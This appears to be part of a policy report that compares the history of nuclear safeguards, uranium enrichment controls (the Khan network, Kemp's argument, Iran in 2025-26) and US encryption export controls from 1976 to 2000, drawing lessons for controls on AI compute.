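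States with very little nuclear material can sign a simplified agreement, but the IAEA decided in 2005 that the original version was too weak and no longer draws any conclusion about the states that still use it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counted 15 of them. These small states are unlikely places to build a bomb, but a smuggler might well prefer a country without inspections.

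The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 created a danger of theft by insiders, which IAEA safeguards were never designed to deal with. Soviet security had depended on closed cities, armed guards and close watch over the staff, and many sites had no accurate inventory. Once wages stopped and the borders opened, a worker could steal material without anyone noticing it was gone. In December 1994 police in Prague seized about 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly a tenth of a significant quantity.

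The response relied mostly on money and cooperation. The United States paid for fences, detectors and proper inventories at Russian sites under a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had started. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory back to Russia. By 2013 the United States had also bought power-station fuel made by diluting 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons. If the weapons uranium was 90% enriched, it came to about 18,000 significant quantities.

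These measures may have done more to keep material out of the wrong hands than any inspection, but they depended on cooperation between Russia and the United States, which has mostly ended. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, reports in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that in May 2025 the United States cancelled its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. In October 2025 Russia formally left the agreement under which both countries had promised to dispose of plutonium from their weapons programmes.

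North Korea showed that a state can also simply leave the treaty. It joined in 1985 and declared in 1992 that it had once separated a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the site indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, after it refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The following year, North Korea made a deal with the United States to shut down its reactor, and it left about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage under the IAEA's watch.

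The deal collapsed in 2002. That December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Any member can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea then extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a weapon in October 2006. The IAEA had known immediately that the rods were no longer under its control, and its board had reported this to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. Inspectors had provided the warning that safeguards are meant to provide more than three years before the test, but other governments failed to stop the programme. A treaty on AI compute would have the same weakness if its members could leave as easily.

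The IAEA now has to monitor North Korea from outside the country. In September 2026 it reported a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The agency relied on satellite images and open sources, including photographs from state media, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). South Korea's defence minister put the North's arsenal at 80 to 120 warheads, as reported in i24NEWS's *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). The wide range gives some idea of how much information other countries lost when the inspectors left.

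### The record in numbers

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could foresee a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 did. In 2026 there are nine: the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five weapon states plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them. The nine held 12,187 warheads in January, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimate reported in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). Counting warheads is getting harder because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, which SIPRI notes ended an official source of data on them.

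Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The difference does not measure what safeguards achieved, because Kennedy was giving a warning and many countries that could have built a weapon had political reasons not to. Whether countries built weapons from safeguarded material is better evidence about the controls. Of the five countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since 1963 and kept them, only North Korea ever accepted safeguards on all its material, and it had to expel the inspectors before it could use the fuel rods they were watching. There is no confirmed case of a state secretly diverting safeguarded material and building a weapon from it, although Iraq was preparing to try.

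States reported 4,626 incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material to the IAEA between 1993 and 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. More than half of the thefts happened during authorised transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) lists 359 incidents, nearly 8% of the total, with a likely link to trafficking or malicious use. These totals include radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which nobody could make into a nuclear weapon. Every known seizure of weapon-usable material has been well below one significant quantity. That is encouraging, but the database contains only incidents that states noticed and chose to report, and staff at the Soviet sites without inventories had little chance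 of noticing missing material.

The IPFM estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, not counting uranium that had been through a reactor, and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. Only about 8 tonnes of the uranium and 165 tonnes of the plutonium were under any international safeguards or monitoring, slightly less than a tenth of the combined total. Reporting of civilian stocks is also incomplete. China had not submitted a plutonium declaration for any year after 2016 when IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) appeared.

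Safeguards have therefore done little to reduce the world's supply of fissile material, most of which is not under safeguards. They are meant for the much smaller amount that belongs to states without nuclear weapons. Those states own about 47 tonnes of plutonium, nearly all of it Japanese, and about 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium alone amounts to almost 6,000 significant quantities. Much of Japan's share is stored in Britain and France, which makes a sudden seizure harder. The rest is safe mainly because Japan does not want a bomb and would expect other countries to find out quickly if it decided to build one.

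## Uranium enrichment: controls when production becomes cheaper and easier to hide

A nuclear weapon needs about as much highly enriched uranium today as it did in 1945, but making that uranium takes far less electricity and space, so more states could now do it, perhaps in secret. Enrichment is therefore the nuclear case most like algorithmic progress in AI.

Enrichment also produces fuel for commercial power reactors. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapon designers want around 90%. The same machines can supply both, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. A country can therefore openly build much of what it would need for a bomb.

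### From gaseous diffusion to centrifuges

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges, which separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238 much as a dairy machine separates cream from milk. The centrifuges kept breaking down, so General Groves dropped them in favour of gaseous diffusion, which was very expensive but more certain to work, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

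Diffusion needed enormous plants, such as the half-mile-long one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In a passage reprinted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that wartime enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, he wrote, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

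Kemp's comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because the wartime complex was built for a much larger output. Two commercial plants at Tricastin in southern France are a fairer comparison. The diffusion plant, which closed in 2012, could use most of the electricity from three nuclear reactors. Its centrifuge replacement needs about a fiftieth as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment.

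| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the same enrichment | About 50 times as much | A fiftieth as much |
| Size | Buildings up to half a mile long | A school cafeteria, for one bomb a year (Kemp's estimate) |
| Visible signs | Huge buildings, power lines, waste heat | An ordinary industrial building, or a tunnel entrance |
| Usual means of detection | Aerial and satellite photographs | Informants, purchase records, dust samples |

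Knowledge of how to build a reliable centrifuge spread largely through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the machines as a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents found him and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* in Physics Today. The United States had once led the field but given it up (Kemp 2009, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*). Zippe's results circulated openly until 1960, when the US government classified centrifuge research and asked West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same.

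Centrifuges kept improving after that. By 2004 the European company Urenco had raised the yearly output of one machine about a hundredfold from its earliest models, according to figures in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. That is roughly 12% a year over four decades, much slower than any common estimate for AI algorithms. Companies need these improvements to compete on price, but most of them hardly matter for proliferation, because a government that wants one bomb a year can manage with the crude machines of the 1960s.

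Diffusion plants were hard to hide, but analysts could still misread photographs of them. American aircraft and satellites photographed China's plant at Lanzhou before the first Chinese nuclear test in 1964, but analysts misjudged its progress and expected a plutonium bomb. Intelligence services looking for centrifuges may not know which building to photograph. In 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, where international inspectors had been present until the year before.

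Other governments learned of Iran's two main enrichment plants before Iran declared them. An exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders announced in 2009 that they had found another under a mountain at Fordow. These discoveries are encouraging, but nobody knows how many plants went unnoticed. Foreign intelligence and inspectors missed most of Iraq's enrichment programme until after the 1991 war.

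### The Khan network

The best-known failure of enrichment controls began inside a company that was trying to keep its technology secret. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that did work for Urenco. There he saw centrifuge designs and learned which companies supplied the parts. After India's nuclear test in 1974 he offered Pakistan's prime minister his help, and at the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with the designs and a list of suppliers. The Dutch authorities already suspected him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said the CIA had asked them to let Khan go so that it could watch him.

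Pakistan bought much of what it needed from European companies. Export lists covered centrifuges and parts made specially for them, so Pakistan's agents ordered unfinished parts, general-purpose machine tools and materials, which were not listed. Many of the sellers broke no law. When a government blocked one product, the agents looked for another supplier or bought the equipment to make it themselves. In 1978, a company in Britain sold Pakistan electrical equipment supposedly for a textile mill. Britain tightened its rules after a member of parliament asked about the sale, but by then Pakistan had some of the equipment. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s, about a decade after Khan's return.

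Khan then turned the purchasing network into a sales business. Iran bought designs and parts in 1987, and North Korea and Libya followed in the 1990s. His associates ran front companies in Dubai and ordered parts from workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian factory whose managers said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had little control over private middlemen in countries outside the group, and these middlemen could have each part made in a different place.

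In October 2003, American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later and handed over its equipment, along with a weapon design the network had supplied. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day.

Supply controls plainly failed, since a private group sold enrichment technology to three governments for more than fifteen years. Intelligence services had known about parts of the business for some time and had chosen to keep watching, so governments are partly to blame for how they used the information they had. But buying the technology was not enough to make it work in Libya, which had ordered something close to a complete programme and had very little running when it gave the equipment up.

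### Kemp's case against denial

Khan's customers may not have needed him. Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without any material that export controls could realistically catch. If he is right, better enforcement would not stop a government from building centrifuges, because it could do so without foreign suppliers.

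Kemp examined the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with a level of skill and staffing that many developing countries could now match, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The American and British governments had reached a similar conclusion in secret studies. Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when once-rare machine tools and engineering skills became common.

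The shift from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges made uranium enrichment easier in one large step. General industrial progress then made it possible for more countries to build centrifuges, even though the basic design stayed the same. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware put similar pressures on controls on AI compute.

Kemp concludes that most states without nuclear weapons are choosing not to build them. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he suggested that such countries value their economic and security ties with the United States more than a weapon they don't urgently need, and that many also see giving up the bomb as part of being a responsible country. He wants governments to put more effort into addressing why states want weapons, by reducing threats to their security and making the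 bomb less of a status symbol.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins notes that this dispute has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. He doubts that one article will settle it, but thinks Kemp's conclusion deserves serious debate.

Kemp's evidence is strongest on how many countries can make a centrifuge. It is weaker on whether they could have secretly enriched enough uranium for a bomb, because most of them never tried, and keeping a whole plant running for a year is much harder than getting one machine to spin in a laboratory. He acknowledges that a state must also be able to manage a research programme. Poor management seems to have been the main obstacle in Libya and possibly in Iraq, and export controls can make it worse.

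### What supply controls still achieve

Even a control that a state can eventually evade may delay it for a long time. Iran bought its first centrifuge technology in 1987 but did not enrich uranium at Natanz until 2006. War, money and politics explain some of those nineteen years, so nobody can say how much of the delay the controls caused. Still, Iran had trouble getting good parts and making the machines reliable, and other governments used the later part of that time to find the programme and start negotiating.

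Delay is most useful when politics changes in the meantime. Argentina and Brazil both worked on enrichment outside international inspection while under military rule. After civilian governments took over, the two countries agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. The change of government mattered more than any embargo, and Brazil had developed its own centrifuges, much as Kemp would predict. But an embargo that slows a programme by five years allows more time for such a political change.

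Controls also help with detection, because a state that cannot buy openly has to use middlemen, who leave records and sometimes talk. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all bought abroad, which suggests that they found building everything at home less attractive than Kemp's argument implies. Kemp could reply that they bought because buying was easy. A programme with no foreign purchases would be harder to find, so controls give the least warning about states that can build everything themselves.

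*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civilian nuclear power similarly gives a country more technical ability, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to notice and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. This political restraint depends partly on supply, because a country with imported reactors and fuel is easier to punish than one that never had them.

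Sabotage has achieved less. Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Saboteurs can exploit foreign parts and software, so here too a state that makes its own equipment is less exposed.

A secret programme would also cost well over Kemp's figure of $20 million for a plant. A government has to pay for development, failed machines and concealment, and may have to build the plant inside a mountain. The expense would not stop a state that thinks its survival is at risk, but it might deter one that only wants the option of building a weapon later.

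Kemp seems right that export controls are not what keeps industrial countries such as Sweden or Japan from having a bomb. The controls have mattered more for poorer and more isolated states, which also have the fewest alliances and trade ties to lose. The two explanations therefore apply mostly to different countries, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of policy.

### Iran, 2025 to 2026

Iran had learned to enrich uranium despite the controls, so other governments had to bargain with it or attack it. Under a 2015 deal, it gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted tight limits in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade.

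The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. At 60%, about 265 kg of that would be uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock, so the estimate is probably very accurate, but they have not been able to verify any of it since the attack.

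Murphy reports that the Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes also led to the end of most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in Cairo in September brought some inspectors back. By 19 November, according to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA 2025), they had inspected many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. The next day the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

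In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The agency and Western governments believed that most of the 60% stock had survived the strikes, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Satellite images could show vehicles outside the tunnel complex but not what they were carrying.

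Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections once more. It returned to the Bushehr power plant in early June, but told its board that month that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The agency also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because Iran had shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

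In June the United States and Iran agreed an initial deal to end the war. The draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials quoted in Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). In November the secretary of Iran's security council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

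The IAEA's report of 13 November recorded no progress on access. Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It said it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed. Six days later, Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The agency is supposed to verify material like the 60% stock every month but had not done so for seventeen months.

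Inspectors are also trying to locate an entire enrichment plant, which they would not have to do with a diffusion plant. Iran declared the new site, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

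Iran offers evidence for both sides of the argument about supply and politics. Supply controls helped delay its nuclear program for many years, and as of early December 2026 there is no public evidence that it has built a weapon. But Iran came very close to weapons-grade uranium while under heavy sanctions, and the 2015 deal reduced its stock of enriched uranium far more than the embargo had. The strikes destroyed equipment that Iran knows how to rebuild, and they may well have given its leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb. If the uranium enriched to 60% survived, bringing it to weapons grade would take a much smaller plant than starting from natural uranium.

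### Laser enrichment and the research behind it

Scientists have tried since the 1970s to enrich uranium with lasers. A cheap and compact laser method could replace the centrifuge, as the centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion, but no company has yet run a commercial laser enrichment plant. The Australian company Silex developed the leading process. In 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of it as restricted data, the category of nuclear secrets that can include a private inventor's work. Australia also classified the technology.

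A laser enrichment plant in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the commission to make applicants assess whether their technology would help nuclear weapons spread. The commission licensed a company to build a laser plant in North Carolina in 2012, and refused the society's request in 2013. The company never built that plant, and in 2025 it applied to build one in Kentucky instead. The society's request seems reasonable, since other governments would learn from a successful commercial plant that the method works.

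Exports face tighter rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists cover equipment made for laser enrichment and some of the general-purpose lasers that could help with it. Britain also has a law against disclosing enrichment technology.

Research faces far fewer controls until someone applies it to uranium. States with an additional protocol, the agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, need only report enrichment research to the agency, though they must do so even if the work involves no nuclear material. The protocol excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, and American export rules contain a similar exemption for fundamental research. A physicist can therefore develop a better laser or study how atoms absorb light, and publish the results, without permission from a nuclear regulator. In principle, an American who worked out a new enrichment method could break the secrecy law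 by publishing it, but that law has little force abroad and has not been tested on appeal in the United States.

Small experiments can also escape notice. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government institute had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. The amount was far too small for a weapon, and the government said it had not approved the work. South Korea disclosed it only after its additional protocol came into force, which is some evidence that reporting rules help. But the disclosure came four years late, and from a country that had decided to cooperate.

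There are good reasons not to restrict basic laser research. It has many uses in medicine, industry and communications, and a regulator could rarely tell in advance which result would matter for uranium. This freedom has done little harm so far, mainly because laser enrichment has turned out to be difficult. If ordinary research produced a much easier method, the present rules would probably not stop its publication, and governments would have to rely more on tracking the uranium itself.

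## Encryption export controls and their collapse, 1976 to 2000

Encryption has no equivalent of uranium, so a government can restrict strong encryption only by restricting the programs or the people who write and sell them. The United States did this through its export laws until January 2000, when it dropped most of the limits. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, draws the usual lesson that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy almost effortlessly. That lesson is correct, but it omits how slowly encryption came into use. Researchers had published the main ideas of modern encryption by the late 1970s, yet for about twenty years most of the world's messages still travelled unencrypted, which suited the agencies behind the controls.

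### How the control worked

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments. The United States therefore put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside weapons, and the State Department ruled on exports with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. An exporter usually needed a licence that named the product and the customer. The department had no deadline and did not have to consider whether the customer could buy something similar elsewhere, and courts could not review its decisions.

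The Commerce Department ran a milder list for dual-use goods. It had to decide on export applications within 120 days, and the law required it to consider foreign availability, meaning whether equivalent products could be bought from countries outside the controls. Companies therefore spent years trying to get encryption moved to the Commerce list.

Americans could use any encryption they wanted within the United States. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that nobody seriously tried to get Congress to restrict domestic use, because export control turned out to limit it anyway. Their history is the fullest short account of the controls, but it is not neutral. Whitfield Diffie had helped invent modern cryptography, and he and Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in unrestricted exports.

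*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report requested by Congress, described two aims behind the controls. They were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing, since companies had to show officials their products before exporting them. Senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run, so even the policy's supporters saw it as a way to gain time.

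The government made exceptions as civilian uses grew. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transfers, and American companies could usually get permission to protect their own foreign offices. By 1990 products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering had moved to the Commerce list. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on an exception for mass-market software. Companies could export it under the Commerce rules if it used one of two approved algorithms with a key of no more than 40 bits. The committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

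### What a key length means

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. The simplest way to break an encrypted message is to try every key until one produces readable text. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. On average, an attacker finds the right key after trying about half of them.

The table shows how long two machines would have needed to try every key. A student at MIT used the first in January 1996, and the second won a code-breaking contest in July 1998. They attacked different algorithms, so the table assumes that each machine's speed would stay the same whatever the key length.

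| Key length | Possible keys | 1996 computer, 830,000 keys a second | 1998 machine, 88 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | About 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years | About 10^20 years |

A billion copies of the 1998 machine would still need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in the algorithm, steal the key or guess a bad password. A computer encrypts with a long key about as quickly as with a short one. A company that sold 40-bit software abroad was therefore selling a deliberately worse product that was no cheaper to make.

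In August 1995 customers learned how much weaker the export products were. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, used 40-bit keys in its export version. Someone had placed an encrypted order with Netscape's online shop under an invented name and address, posted a recording of it, and challenged readers to break it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, found the key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Another group had found it two hours earlier. Later that month volunteers on the internet broke a second message in less than 32 hours, and the MIT student then did the same job in eight days on one graphics computer that cost $83,000.

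Netscape replied that 40-bit keys were still enough to protect consumers' credit card purchases, because the computer time needed to break one cost more than the information was worth. It advised customers to use the 128-bit version where they could and explained that export controls barred it from selling that version abroad. The company already wanted the controls changed, and the break gave it a good argument when it asked customers to help lobby the government.

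The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) lasted only three years longer. IBM had designed DES, the NSA had modified it, and the US government had adopted it in 1977 for its own unclassified data. American officials maintained in the 1990s that breaking one DES message would take months on a huge network of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. According to EFF, it cost less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days. The result was somewhat lucky, since the machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that six months later the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

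These breaks also show that the encryption allowed under the fixed 40-bit limit protected less and less as computers got faster, so the limit became stricter every year, unlike a fixed compute cap. In early 1996 seven cryptographers, hired by a software industry group, recommended at least 75 bits for commercial data and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay safe for twenty years, according to the IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). Their estimate implies one extra bit every sixteen months. At that rate, the government needed to add only four or five bits between 1992 and 1998 to keep the limit equally strict, but it added sixteen.

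### Published research, PGP and the courts

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key in advance, perhaps by courier. In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Work like this led to public-key cryptography, which lets people shop safely on websites they have never visited. Public-key cryptography and the publication of DES started a rush of papers, books and conferences.

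The NSA tried to slow this down. According to the National Research Council, an NSA employee unofficially told a professional society that a talk by the Stanford group might break export law. The university's lawyers reviewed the matter, and the talk went ahead. The agency also had a secrecy order placed on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application. According to Diffie and Landau, the government wanted the kind of "born classified" power over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy. The NSA hoped a committee would support legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers for comment.

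The explicit know-how had therefore spread by about 1980, but good products came slowly, partly because few people had the tacit skill to build them. When the National Research Council's committee reviewed brochures and manuals for foreign encryption products, it found basic mistakes in the products. One British program accepted keys of a single character, and an Israeli one let the user set the minimum key length to zero. The committee did not think American products were any better on average. In one informal test, a reviewer with no training in cryptography opened the protected files of four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

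A good programmer's skill, unlike a bomb designer's, goes into the product, so everyone who copies the program benefits from it. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It combined methods others had already published and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. From 1992 its main algorithm was a Swiss one with 128-bit keys. Copies spread abroad over the internet almost immediately, much as the weights of an AI model can today.

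A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book, and a prosecutor would have found it awkward to explain why the same code was legal in a book but a munition on a disk. EFF used the same loophole when it published the design of its DES machine only on paper.

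Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm online without a licence, and he argued in court that the licence requirement violated his right to free speech. A federal court in California agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of appeal judges ruled for him in 1999. The appeal court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. When the government relaxed its rules, it asked the court to treat the dispute as over, and the rehearing never took place. A judge in Ohio had rejected a similar claim in 1998, so the law was still unsettled. As in the *Progressive* case, the government avoided a final ruling on whether it could restrict what private citizens published.

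The growth of open-source software, whose programmers share their source code freely, made the question more urgent. Export law was designed for products made by an identifiable company that could apply for a licence, and it was hard to apply to programs that volunteers in a dozen countries wrote together. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. Diffie and Landau write that few people who posted such code complied with the rules, whose legal basis was doubtful.

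### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different kind of control, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit algorithm that the government kept secret. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt it. Engineers call this key escrow because a third party holds the key in case someone else becomes entitled to it.

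The Clipper chip was the closest the government came to a controlled input for encryption. The National Research Council observed that officials can control encryption hardware much as they control other munitions, while a disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk. The government could have counted chips as it counts fuel assemblies if strong encryption had required them, but ordinary computers could run other strong encryption without the chip. The chip also offered foreign buyers protection from everyone except the American government, which many of them worried about most.

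The government adopted Clipper as a standard in February 1994, but it found few buyers. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the escrow feature and keep the encryption. Officials then offered looser export rules to companies that would build in access themselves. In 1995 they proposed to allow exports of 64-bit software if an approved party held the keys. In late 1996 they offered two years of fairly free 56-bit exports to companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for much the same approach as escrow.

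An interim rule of 30 December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), moved encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Industry had wanted such a change for years, but the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a say. In September 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, but EFF had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier, and customers by then expected 128 bits.

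Key recovery may also have weakened support for the controls within the government. Officials defended it in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and child abusers, so their proposals came to fit the needs of police, who want to read a particular suspect's messages under a court order. Intelligence agencies instead want to sift through enormous numbers of foreign messages in secret. Diffie and Landau argue that these agencies lost interest in the policy as they saw that it no longer served them. They cite no internal documents for this, but their account would help explain why the final retreat met so little resistance.

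### Foreign products and the cost to American companies

Companies had long argued that the controls shifted sales to foreign competitors. The best-known evidence came from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a study by researchers at George Washington University and a security company. They counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about eighteen months earlier. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

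Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted products, which is weak evidence of how many people used them. The National Research Council had already criticized an earlier version because its compilers had brochures for every product but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

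The two findings are compatible because foreign companies sold many separate security programs, but most people use encryption only if it is built into their browser, email program or operating system, and American companies dominated the market for those. The controls therefore still restricted the mass market to some extent long after separate products had become common. Schneier (1999) complains in *International Cryptography* that officials first denied that foreign products existed and then, after surveys had found hundreds, said they were no good. The complaint is fair, though the stronger official argument was mainly about convenience, not quality.

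That advantage was beginning to erode. Brokat, a German company, got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The committee reasonably concluded that American companies with weak encryption could also lose sales of the software sold with it. It also found that the campaign for key recovery had hurt American companies, because foreign competitors and governments were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

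The export controls hurt Americans too. Large software companies made about half their sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of their products. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops and offered a weak one as a free download, and most Americans chose the download because it was easier. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption, and buyers who wanted stronger encryption had to replace that component themselves. One multinational company had trouble getting permission to encrypt files at a support office in China because a Chinese firm owned the site, and burglars then copied the office's papers and computer files.

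The National Research Council's committee gave these complaints official weight in 1996. Many of its sixteen members were former government officials, thirteen had security clearances, and many critics of the policy expected the committee to support the administration. Instead, it concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It advised the government to let companies export DES easily and to relax the controls gradually, without abolishing them. The administration largely ignored this advice at first.

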